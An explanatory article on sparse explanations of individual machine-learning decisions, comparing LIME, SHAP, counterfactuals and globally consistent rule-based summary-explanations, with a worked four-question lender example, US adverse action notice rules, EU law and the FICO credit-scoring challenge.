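# Sparse summary explanations: short reasons for individual model decisions

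## What a short explanation of one decision is

In machine learning, a sparse explanation accounts for a single decision by naming only a few of the facts behind it. A bank's model may use dozens of facts about a loan applicant, but a rejected applicant may hear about only two, such as a missed payment and a short credit history. Researchers have built many methods for picking those few facts, and lenders in some countries must by law give applicants such reasons. The methods give different reasons for the same decision more often than a newcomer might expect, largely because they are designed to answer different questions about it.

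The models in question are classifiers. A classifier is a procedure that takes a description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "refuse" or "approve". Usually a computer has fitted the procedure to past records. The description consists of individual inputs called features, such as the length of an applicant's credit history. Researchers call the returned label a prediction, even when it serves as a decision and forecasts nothing. Many classifiers first compute a numerical score and then compare it with a threshold. A condition is a test on one feature, such as "credit history of 48 months or less". The size of an explanation is the number of features or conditions in it, and an explanation is sparse if that number is small.

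### A lender with four questions

A small invented example makes the methods easy to check by hand. A lender asks four yes-or-no questions about each applicant and adds up points: 3 for a missed payment (D), 2 for a short credit history (S), 2 for a high balance (H) and 1 for many recent credit inquiries (N). It refuses anyone with 4 points or more. Ann has a missed payment and a short history, but not a high balance or many recent inquiries. Her answers are written as 1100, in the order D, S, H, N, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. She scores 5 points, so the lender refuses her.

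The lender also keeps records of nine past applicants.

| Past applicant | D | S | H | N | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | Refused |
| 1110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | Refused |
| 1011 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Refused |
| 0110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Refused |
| 0101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Approved |
| 0011 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Approved |
| 0001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Approved |
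| 0100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Approved |
| 0000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Approved |

Four yes-or-no features allow sixteen combinations, so the records cover a little over half of them. Nobody in the records has exactly Ann's answers.

### Explaining a model and explaining a decision

Listing the points and the threshold explains this lender's whole model. Many models in use are too large to explain this way. A random forest, a common kind of classifier, may combine the votes of a thousand decision trees. But a single decision from such a model can still have a simple reason. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, imagine an applicant for a large loan who has a job, a bank account and no criminal record, but no credit history. The missing history outweighs everything else, so that one feature explains the refusal, however many features the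 model uses. They call this decision sparsity, as distinct from the sparsity of the whole model.

A reason that explains a model's decision about one person may not explain its decisions about others. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) gives the example of an applicant whose income is below the model's threshold. Knowing this applicant's income is enough to predict the refusal with high probability. Across all applicants, income alone may predict the model's decisions poorly, because they can depend on how income combines with debt.

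Short reasons are easy to make up, so researchers also ask that an explanation be faithful, meaning true of how the model behaves and not just plausible to the reader. The precise definition varies by method. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) splits faithfulness into two measurable properties. An explanation method is consistent if any two cases that receive the same explanation also receive the same prediction. It is sufficient if, whenever the reason given for one case also holds for another, both get the same prediction, even if the method would explain the second case differently. Both properties are matters of degree, measured as the probability that the predictions match over the cases that arise in practice.

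### LIME and SHAP

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), one of two widely used methods that explain a prediction by giving each feature a weight. LIME requires only the ability to run the classifier, not access to its internals. To explain how a document was classified, LIME makes many copies of it with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a linear model, in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount, to minimize the weighted squared difference between the model's output and the classifier's. The user sets in advance the maximum number of words, K, that can have a nonzero weight. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94%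 accuracy. LIME picked out words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic, and this is useful for whoever built the classifier to know. But the fit is only local, and if the classifier behaves erratically even close to the original document, no short linear model will match it.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average output, reveal the case's features one at a time, and credit each feature with the change in expected output when it appears. Since the change can depend on what is already known, they average over every possible order. The credits then add up exactly to the gap between this case's output and the average, and Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add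 up feature credits, only this division satisfies three natural requirements, of which that exact sum is one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still counts Shapley values among the most popular approaches to explaining models. For a model that adds up points, with features treated as independent, the formula is short: the feature's points times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. With the nine past applicants supplying the averages, Ann's credits are:

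- missed payment: 3 × (1 − 3/9) = +2.00
- short history: 2 × (1 − 4/9) = +1.11
- high balance: 2 × (0 − 5/9) = −1.11
- many inquiries: 1 × (0 − 4/9) = −0.44

They sum to 1.56, which is Ann's 5 points minus the average of 3.44.

### What a list of important features leaves out

To shorten Ann's list, a lender would naturally keep the two features that count against her and write that it refused her for a missed payment and a short history. But the lender approved applicant 0100, who also has a short history. Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, regard this kind of inconsistency as perhaps the most serious fault of explanations in general. A person is told she was refused because her credit history was no more than ten years long, then meets someone with a shorter history who got the credit. Nothing in the list is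 false about Ann's score, but the list doesn't show whether either fact was enough alone or whether the refusal depended on both together.

LIME can go wrong even when nobody shortens its output further. Dasgupta and colleagues built a classifier on two numbers that returns one label when the numbers have the same sign and the other label when they don't. The cases (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) therefore get opposite predictions. LIME gave both the same explanation, a weight of 0.44 on the second number and none on the first, though the sign of the first number is all that separates them. Full SHAP values can't fail in this way, because they add up to the output: identical lists imply identical outputs. The guarantee goes when the list gets short. Dasgupta and colleagues also reduced SHAP's output to its five largest features and their signs, and on a dataset with seven types of forest cover,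 two cases with the same shortened list had the same prediction only about 41% of the time. (Some of their other low scores mean less, since their estimate gives zero to any explanation that appears only once. On the forest data few did.)

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) make a different complaint in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, that a feature's weight doesn't show what would happen if the feature changed. Suppose one system returns yes if A *or* B is present, and another only if A *and* B are. For a case with both, SHAP applied to the decision assigns A and B half the credit each under either system. But changing the decision requires removing both features under the "or" system, while removing either one is enough under the "and" system. They also construct a case where a feature's weight is exactly zero, because its effects cancel across the orders in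 which features are added, yet removing that feature alone reverses the decision.

Those are toy examples, but the same problem occurs in lending data. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a model on loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform, and simulated a lender that refuses anyone with an estimated chance of default above 23%. SHAP ranked the loan amount as the most important feature in all four refusals they examined. For one refusal, they searched for sets of features that would reverse the decision if moved to the average, and found six. Reducing the loan amount by $16,122 would have been enough on its own, and so would a higher income together with a longer credit history. An applicant could not have learned either fact from the weights. Fernández-Loría and colleagues add that this is not a criticism of the weighting methods, which were built to explain a model's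 numerical output rather than the decision based on it. That seems fair, but it doesn't help an applicant who was given the weights as reasons.

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, tested the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest on three sets of income and credit data. They let only one feature change to see whether its value was necessary for the prediction, then held it fixed and let everything else change to see whether it was sufficient. The top features were often neither. On two of the datasets, changing the features outside the top three reversed predictions more easily than changing any of the top three. The two rankings also conflicted for a model of hospital admissions with over 200 features, where LIME put the patient's chief complaint first and SHAP put demographic features first. *A unified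 framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) also notes that the two methods can rank the same inputs completely differently for one prediction.

### Three questions about one decision

An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may want any of at least three things. The first is a set of facts that were enough for the decision, whatever else the application contained. The second is a set of changes that would have reversed it. The third is what similar cases had in common and how they were decided.

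Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, compare three explanations that Bob might get after his application for life insurance is refused. A list of weights (age 35%, blood pressure 20%, smoking 10%) gives him little more than a ranking. If he hears that he would get the policy by giving up smoking, he knows what to do, but he will feel cheated when he learns that his friend Charlie smokes and has a policy. If he hears that the insurer refuses everybody who smokes and has a blood pressure of 140 or more, he has no advice to act on, but he can infer that Charlie's blood pressure is lower. This rule assures Bob only that the insurer treats everyone who fits it alike. Geng and colleagues say it assures him that the decision is fair, but an insurer can apply a bad rule to everyone.

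The change that would help Bob is a counterfactual explanation, and the insurer can establish it with just one altered application that succeeds. Showing that certain facts were enough is much harder, because the claim covers every possible applicant who shares them. It is easier to make a claim about past applicants only. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of telling an applicant that a model predicted default for all 594 other past applicants whose accounts had an average age below 48 months. Anyone with the records can check that statement. But it doesn't cover combinations that are missing from the records, and it could be true even of a model that ignores the age of accounts and relies on something correlated with it. Rudin and Shaposhnik prefer the term "summary-explanation" for this second reason, because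 the rule summarizes what the model did without claiming to show how.

### Why size matters

The argument for keeping explanations short usually rests on the limits of human memory. Sun and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller, whose 1956 paper popularized "seven plus or minus two" as the number of items a person can handle at once. Later memory research put the limit closer to four, and Koriche and Bounia cite psychological work that puts it at four or five interacting variables. They add that the number of features understates the burden, because the combinations multiply. Three yes-or-no features have 8 possible combinations, while five features with four values each have 1,024.

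These figures come from laboratory memory tasks, such as repeating back strings of digits, not from tests of explanations. Someone with a refusal letter can read it twice, but may also have to work out how the reasons combine and what to do about them, which is harder than recalling digits. Given the memory figures, forty reasons are very likely too many, but finding out whether two serve an applicant better than five takes experiments that vary the length of the explanation. The designers of these methods have picked their own limits. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed ten image patches per explanation when they ran LIME on photographs, and suggested that K could be as large as the user can handle. Sun and colleagues hope for one to three features and treat five to seven as the most that still counts as sparse.

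## The reasons a lender must give for refusing credit

Lenders in the United States began sending short explanations of individual decisions in the 1970s, some forty years before LIME and SHAP. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and in 1976 Congress amended it to make them give reasons when they turn someone down. Under Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, a lender that refuses an application, closes a credit account or declines to raise a credit limit must send the customer an adverse action notice. The notice either gives the reasons or explains how to get them. The lender must send it within 30 days of receiving a completed application.

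### What counts as a reason

Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or missed the qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, gives more detail in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. Under the commentary, a lender may list only factors it really used, and it must include every principal one, even one the applicant would find odd, such as the age of a car. But it needn't say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" even though "too short a period of residence" would be clearer. By that standard, a notice to Ann could name her payment record and the length of her credit history without saying what was wrong with either.

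The factors a lender can name depend on how it made the decision. If a loan officer decided, the reasons must come from the parts of the file that the officer reviewed. If the applicant passed an automated score and an officer then refused the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the score used the same facts. Some lenders also refuse automatically on a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, and must then name that fact. Only in this case is the listed reason certain to have been enough for the refusal. However, an applicant who reads "bankruptcy" on a notice may not know whether it triggered an automatic refusal or only lowered the score.

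Regulation B doesn't set the number of reasons a lender must give. The CFPB says only that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, and it applies the same figure to the combined total when some reasons come from a credit score and others from a loan officer. It cites no experiment for the figure, which happens to match the lower estimates of how many items people can hold in memory.

The refusal letter may also contain a second short list. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a lender that used a credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the FCRA protects only consumers but also applies to decisions about jobs and insurance, while ECOA covers credit for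 both consumers and businesses. The two lists can differ because the FCRA list explains the score and the ECOA list explains the refusal. For example, a lender may refuse someone with an excellent credit score because their income is too low for the loan. The CFPB therefore doesn't accept the FCRA list as a substitute for the ECOA list.

### Choosing the reasons from a score

A lender whose scoring system uses thirty factors, for example, needs a way to choose which four to mention. The CFPB describes two methods it accepts. In both, the lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with an average and picks the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below it. The average can come from all applicants or only from those whose total scores were at or just above the passing mark. A lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

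Ann's lender counts points against an applicant, so the principal reasons in her case are the factors on which she scores furthest *above* the average. Two of the nine past applicants, 0101 and 0011, only just passed, with 3 points each.

| | Missed payment | Short history | High balance | Many inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's points | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all nine applicants | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.44 |
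| Ann's difference from all nine | +2.00 | +1.11 | −1.11 | −0.44 |
| Average of the two who just passed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann's difference from those two | +3 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Either way, Ann's two reasons are the missed payment and the short history, in that order. Her differences from the average of all nine exactly equal her SHAP values, so a lender that applies this part of the commentary to a simple scorecard is computing SHAP values.

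The two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. Past applicant 1011 had a missed payment, a high balance and many inquiries. This applicant was 0.56 points worse on inquiries than the average of all nine applicants, so a lender could list inquiries as a third reason. But both applicants who barely passed also had many inquiries, so the difference from their average is zero. Two lenders with the same scorecard and records could therefore send this person different lists, each using a method the CFPB accepts. The Sparse Explanation Value also uses a comparison with approved applicants, in a more elaborate form.

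### What Ann can't learn from her notice

As with a shortened SHAP list, Ann can't tell from her notice whether either reason was enough for a refusal, or whether fixing one would have got her the loan. When the lender compares her with the average of all applicants, this is because the calculation never uses the threshold. If the lender had refused people at 3 points, or at 2, Ann's differences from the nine applicants would have been the same, and so would her notice, even though the facts she might want to know would have been quite different.

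| The lender refuses at | Enough for refusal on its own | Would reverse the refusal if fixed alone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points (the actual rule) | Neither | Either |
| 3 points | Missed payment | Missed payment |
| 2 points | Either | Neither |

Comparing Ann with applicants who just passed takes the threshold into account, but the reasons are still ambiguous. Another applicant, Ben, has a missed payment, a short history and many inquiries, and so scores 6 points. Compared with the two who just passed, he is 3 points worse on missed payments, 1 point worse on history and no worse on inquiries. He therefore gets the same two reasons as Ann, with the same points. But Ann would have got the loan with either problem fixed, while Ben would have got it only without the missed payment, because a longer credit history alone would still have left him with 4 points and a refusal.

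How much this matters depends on what the notice is for. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a policy statement on complex algorithms, draws on court rulings and a 1976 Senate report to identify two main purposes. The first is to prevent discrimination, because lenders who know they must explain a decision will be less inclined to make it on forbidden grounds. The second is to educate applicants, who can then correct a mistake in their records or try to improve their standing. Ann's notice is good for correcting mistakes, because if she has never missed a payment, she knows which entry to dispute. It is much weaker as advice, since Ben could wait years for his history to lengthen and find that it made no difference. Its value against discrimination depends mostly on what lenders do before they send it, because one applicant's list doesn't show how the lender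 treated anyone else.

### Models without a score for each factor

The accepted methods assume that the system scores each factor separately. Ann's lender does this, but a random forest does not, because the effect of one feature can depend on all the others. A lender with such a model has to construct the separate scores, typically with a method like SHAP, or change the model.

In 2022 the CFPB wrote that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons whatever technology they use, so a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that it can't identify its reasons for refusing credit. Nor can a lender defend itself by saying that it doesn't understand its own methods. In a footnote the agency added that explanations computed after the fact only approximate the model, and that the lender must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. This check matters because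 LIME and SHAP often rank the same inputs differently.

A second policy statement, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), covers the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms. Under the circular, a lender can't rely on the checklist if the reasons on it don't accurately and specifically state why the lender refused credit. Without this rule, a lender with an unusual model might tick the nearest reason.

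Some lenders were not meeting these standards. According to JD Supra's *CFS Bites of the Month*, a legal digest, CFPB examiners reported that auto lenders with scoring models that sometimes used more than a thousand input variables had not validated that their procedures for selecting reasons gave accurate results. Because a notice lists only about four reasons, a faulty procedure could easily select plausible ones that have little to do with the decision, and the applicant would have no way of noticing.

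### What remains of the CFPB's guidance

In the Federal Register (2025), the CFPB announced on May 12, 2025 that it was withdrawing both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. It gave three reasons: that it would issue guidance only when necessary and when doing so reduced the burden of compliance, that it was cutting back its own enforcement, and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on documents that were never binding. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it might reissue some of the documents. The CFPB's page for the 2023 circular now carries only a notice that the agency has archived the content.

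The withdrawal removed an explicit statement that complexity is no excuse, but it didn't exempt lenders that use complex models from giving reasons. Congress wrote that requirement into ECOA, and the official commentary still contained the rules on principal reasons, accuracy and selection methods in August 2026, after a revision of Regulation B took effect on July 21. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, the revision's three main changes concern other matters. The most important is that a lending practice no longer violates the regulation merely because it disproportionately affects a protected group.

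The chance that a federal agency will act on a bad notice has changed more. The Federal Register announcement included a promise not to prioritize enforcement against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance. State attorneys general and other federal regulators keep their own powers. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has also advised consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in lawsuits.

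Liput (2026), the head of a mortgage risk-management firm, wrote in the column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the CFPB had issued a "Circular 2026-03" in May 2026. This would mean that the agency had changed its position since withdrawing its May 2022 circular. But the column's description closely matches that circular, whose number differs by one digit. The CFPB's *Recent updates* log, which consists mostly of press releases and reports, lists no new guidance on adverse action notices. The column probably describes the old circular under the wrong date.

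### Bank regulators in November 2026

On November 4, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees large national banks, gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after a recent executive order's term for AI, covers credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and other everyday business. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, reported that examiners should not treat AI as a unique risk, and that banks usually follow such guidance closely although it isn't binding.

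NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework ignores the risk to fair lending when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons. The OCC's position, as summarized in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), is that the framework supplements existing practices for managing models and complying with the law, and doesn't create a separate regime for AI. On that view, the framework doesn't need to restate Regulation B, which applies to both neural networks and loan officers. That is legally correct, but the auto lenders with a thousand inputs were also subject to Regulation B, and examiners found the fault only by looking at how those lenders chose their reasons.

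The Federal Reserve raised a different concern the same month. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) covered a warning, associated with Governor Michael Barr, that the rent and employment records used to judge borrowers can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. An accurate notice offers little protection against this, because a lender could truthfully list "rental history" as a principal reason without telling the applicant whether it was standing in for race. If the record came from a consumer reporting company, the lender must at least name that company, so the applicant knows where to check it.

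Colorado's AI act, as first passed in 2024, would have required more than the federal notice. A company that used a high-risk AI system to refuse someone a loan, a job or a home would have had to state the principal reasons, how and how much the system contributed to the decision, and what kinds of data the system used and where the data came from. Legislators later amended the act, and the amended version applies from January 2027.

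### The European Union's version

European law comes closer to answering the question Ann's notice leaves open. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's finances as too weak.

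The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to the customer's data to reach that result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation isn't enough. The customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the decision and how the agency used them. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to say to what extent a change in the data would have changed the result. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

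Following the Court's suggestion, a lender might tell Ann that without the missed payment she would have had 2 points and got the loan. It might tell Ben that a longer credit history alone would not have helped him. But the Court didn't require explanations to take this form, or specify how many reasons to give. A company with a large model could find hundreds of changes that would reverse a decision, and would still have to choose which to mention.

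Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based on the output of certain high-risk systems, which include those used to assess people's creditworthiness. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so data protection rules may matter more for many refused borrowers. Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 would apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, including those that define them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The proposed delay didn't cover Article 86, which is in a different chapter, but if no credit-scoring system legally counts as high-risk until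 then, borrowers could make little use of the right in the meantime.

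## Rules that hold for every past applicant: the FICO loan data

A summary-explanation shows an applicant how the lender treated other people, which a refusal notice doesn't. It consists of a short rule that fits the applicant and a count of the past applicants who also fit it. The model must have made the same prediction for all of them. The method grew out of a 2018 credit-scoring competition, and most of the evidence about it comes from the competition's data.

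### The challenge

FICO (2018), the company behind the best-known American credit scores, announced the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge in April of that year, with partners that included MIT, Oxford and Imperial College. It released about 10,000 anonymized records of homeowners who had applied for a home equity line of credit, a flexible loan secured on the borrower's house. Each record has 23 features from credit bureau files and a label showing whether the person fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account. The label exists only for people who opened an account, so the data contain no refusals. A model predicts whether someone will default, and a lender could then refuse the people predicted to default.

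A team based mostly at Duke University entered the challenge and described its requirements in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018). FICO asked for a model of default risk, an explanation of the model as a whole, and explanations of single predictions. The estimated risk also had to move in only one direction as each of several features increased. For example, a longer credit history should never raise the estimated risk.

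FICO named winners from IBM, Duke and New York University. It gave the highest score to the team whose explanations were most useful to a data scientist who knew the field but couldn't see the model's prediction. The score also took into account how long the explanations took to go through. This is a reasonable test for FICO's own staff, but it doesn't show whether a refused homeowner would understand the explanations. Chen and colleagues, the Duke team that won the FICO Recognition Award, wrote in their entry that they weren't sure they had served FICO's needs as well as its customers', since a company might prefer to keep its model secret.

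### A rule about 700 people

One of the team's published rules explains the prediction for a person listed as Observation 6, whom their model rated a high risk. It has two conditions:

- an external risk estimate of 63 or less
- a revolving burden of 73 or more

The external risk estimate is a score from an outside source, and higher scores mean lower risk. The revolving burden is the balance on credit cards and similar accounts as a percentage of the credit limit. In the records, 700 people (7.1%) met both conditions, and the model predicted a high risk of default for every one of them.

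Rudin and Shaposhnik, who were both on the Duke team, define such rules by three requirements. The person must satisfy all of the rule's conditions (relevance). Every recorded case that satisfies them must have received the same prediction as the person (global consistency). The rule must also be interpretable, which in practice means that it has few conditions. The rule's support is the number of recorded cases that satisfy it. They want support to be large because people trust a rule that covers many cases, and because a rule that covers only a handful may fit them by accident.

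Here, "global" means only that a rule holds for every applicant in the records. Geng and colleagues call this "data consistency" and reserve "global" for rules that hold for every possible applicant.

Dropping a condition from a two-condition rule can make it false. This may have happened to Chen and colleagues' example, the rule about 594 past applicants whose accounts averaged less than 48 months. Peng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining with Greater Support*, quote a rule with the same support and a second condition, an external risk estimate of 63 or less. Both versions could cover 594 people only if nearly everyone with such young accounts also had a low risk estimate, so the shorter version has probably lost a condition. An applicant given the shorter rule could easily meet someone with young accounts and a good prediction, which these rules should prevent.

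The 700-person rule has a different weakness as a reason for refusal, because its first condition is a score from someone else's system. The applicant would learn that this score was low but not what lowered it, which is close to saying they "missed the qualifying score," a reason Regulation B doesn't accept.

### Finding the shortest rule for Ann

A rule for Ann, whose answers are 1100, can contain only conditions that are true of her, because she has to satisfy it. Each of these conditions excludes some of the five past applicants whom the lender approved.

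| Condition that Ann meets | Approved applicants it excludes |
|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0101, 0011, 0001, 0100, 0000 |
| Short history | 0011, 0001, 0000 |
| No high balance | 0011 |
| Few recent inquiries | 0101, 0011, 0001 |

A rule is globally consistent if its conditions together exclude all five. The shortest such rule is therefore the smallest set of conditions whose lists together contain every approved applicant. Finding it is the minimum set cover problem.

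For Ann, the shortest rule has one condition, the missed payment, which excludes all five on its own. The lender refused all three past applicants with a missed payment (1010, 1110 and 1011). Every consistent rule for Ann must include this condition, because applicant 0100, like her, had a short history, no high balance and few inquiries, but got the loan.

The answer differs from Ann's refusal notice, which gave a short history as a second reason. It also differs from the lender's scorecard. A missed payment is worth 3 points and the lender refuses at 4, so an applicant with a missed payment and no other problem would get the loan. The records contain no such applicant. If the lender approved one, Ann's shortest rule would have to include a short history as well, and its support would fall from three people to one.

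With any set of records, adding a case with the opposite prediction can make the shortest rule longer but never shorter, because the rule must exclude that case too. Rules can therefore be short because the model behaves simply or because there are few records.

### The integer program

A computer solves the problem as an integer program, which means that it looks for whole numbers that minimize or maximize some quantity while obeying a list of inequalities. Let d, s, h and n be 1 if the rule includes Ann's condition on missed payments, history, balance or inquiries, and 0 if it doesn't. The program minimizes d + s + h + n, with one inequality for each approved applicant:

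- 0101: d + n ≥ 1
- 0011: d + s + h + n ≥ 1
- 0001: d + s + n ≥ 1
- 0100: d ≥ 1
- 0000: d + s ≥ 1

Each line lists the features on which one applicant differs from Ann, and the rule must use at least one of them. The fourth line requires d to be 1, which also satisfies all the other lines.

For an applicant who meets n conditions, let b₁ to bₙ be 1 or 0 according to whether the rule includes each condition, and let zᵢₚ be 1 if recorded case i fails condition p and 0 otherwise. The general program is then:

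- minimize b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ
- subject to zᵢ₁b₁ + zᵢ₂b₂ + … + zᵢₙbₙ ≥ 1 for every case i with the opposite prediction

Rudin and Shaposhnik call this algorithm BinMinSetCover because it applies to binary (yes-or-no) features. It needs only the records and the model's predictions for them, so it works for any classifier. If the conditions include both the "yes" and the "no" version of each feature, a consistent rule always exists, because a rule that includes every condition true of the applicant covers only identical cases, which the model gives the same prediction. However, such a rule would be too long to be useful as an explanation.

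### How hard the search is

Rudin and Shaposhnik proved that finding the shortest rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Their proof turns any set cover problem into a problem about loan records. In set cover, the goal is to find the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every element of a list. The proof creates one recorded case for each element and one yes-or-no feature for each set, with the answer "no" where the element belongs to the set. All these cases have the same prediction, and a new person who answers "yes" to everything has the opposite one. Each feature in the new person's rule excludes exactly the elements of the corresponding set, so the shortest rule that excludes every case gives the smallest cover. A fast algorithm for finding the shortest rule would therefore also solve set cover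 quickly, and set cover is known to be NP-hard.

A quick approximate method, known as a greedy method, repeatedly chooses the condition that excludes the most remaining cases until none are left. In the worst case, its rule can be longer than the shortest possible rule by a factor of roughly the natural logarithm of the number of cases to exclude. (The preprint uses the number of features in the logarithm, but the standard result uses the number of cases.) With about 5,000 cases to exclude, the factor is between 8 and 10, so if the shortest rule has two conditions, the method is guaranteed only to find one with fewer than about twenty.

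In practice the worst case seems to be rare. Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations*, compared exact and approximate searches on 35 datasets, some with more than a thousand features. They trained a random forest on each dataset and explained ten of its predictions, using up to 10,000 records. The shortest consistent rules had 2.36 conditions on average and at most six. A heuristic that starts with the features that have the widest coverage found rules averaging 2.48 conditions. The heuristic took 0.11 seconds on average and about one second at worst, while the exact search took 1.36 seconds on average and 216 seconds at worst. These averages exclude the 28 of 350 predictions on which rival methods ran out of time or memory, and some of those may have been harder than usual.

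They also tested an earlier method that, like the heuristic, guarantees only that no condition can be dropped from a rule. Such a rule may be longer than necessary, because a different, smaller set of conditions could also work. The earlier method took 0.15 seconds on average and produced rules with an average of 3.44 conditions.

### Looking for more support

The shortest rule may cover very few people. A second program, BinMaxSupport, looks for the rule with the most support among those with at most K conditions. It adds a variable rⱼ for each recorded case j with the same prediction as the applicant, equal to 1 if the program counts that case as support:

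- maximize the sum of all the rⱼ
- subject to zᵢ₁b₁ + … + zᵢₙbₙ ≥ 1 for every case i with the opposite prediction
- zⱼ₁b₁ + … + zⱼₙbₙ ≤ M(1 − rⱼ) for every case j with the same prediction
- b₁ + … + bₙ ≤ K

The second inequality stops the program from counting cases that don't fit the rule. Its left side is the number of chosen conditions that case j fails. If rⱼ is 1, the right side is 0, so the case must meet every chosen condition. If rⱼ is 0, the right side is M, a number large enough that the inequality has no effect.

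In the fuller version, the program maximizes a weighted difference between support and size. If support has a weight of 1 and size has a weight of 10, a rule with one fewer condition can cover ten fewer cases and still score the same.

Adding a condition to a rule can only remove people from it, but allowing more conditions can still increase the support by making it possible to switch to a different rule with looser conditions. The 700-person rule requires a risk estimate of 63 or less. Chen and colleagues also published a high-risk rule with three conditions that covers 812 people. It requires a risk estimate of 71 or less, a recent credit inquiry, and payment problems on at least 16% of accounts.

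OptConsistentRule, the procedure the team built for its loan tool, uses the two programs in turn. It first finds the smallest rule size, then looks for the largest support at that size and with one and two more conditions. It returns the shortest rule whose support is above a minimum set by the user.

For the challenge, Chen and colleagues calculated rules in advance for everyone in the records and for 10,000 randomly generated applicants, so that their website could respond quickly. The website looked first for a rule with support above 10, then for one with support of at least 5, and displayed an error message if it found neither. Chen and colleagues regarded an applicant who got this message as an outlier whom no rule describes. This is sensible for a demonstration, but a lender must give reasons to everyone it refuses, so it would need another method for these applicants.

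### Choosing the thresholds

With yes-or-no features, the only choice is which conditions to include. A numeric feature such as the risk estimate also needs a threshold, and there may be hundreds to choose from. Rudin and Shaposhnik showed that the smallest number of conditions a rule needs can be found using only the applicant's own values as thresholds.

The algorithm ContMinSetCover sets every threshold to the applicant's own value and then solves the same set cover problem as before. Ignoring other thresholds can't make it miss a shorter rule, because any consistent rule can be tightened to the applicant's values without adding conditions. For example, if an applicant has a risk estimate of 58 and a consistent rule requires 63 or less, the 63 can be changed to 58. The applicant still fits the rule, and everyone who fits the new version also fitted the old one, so the new version includes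 no case with the opposite prediction.

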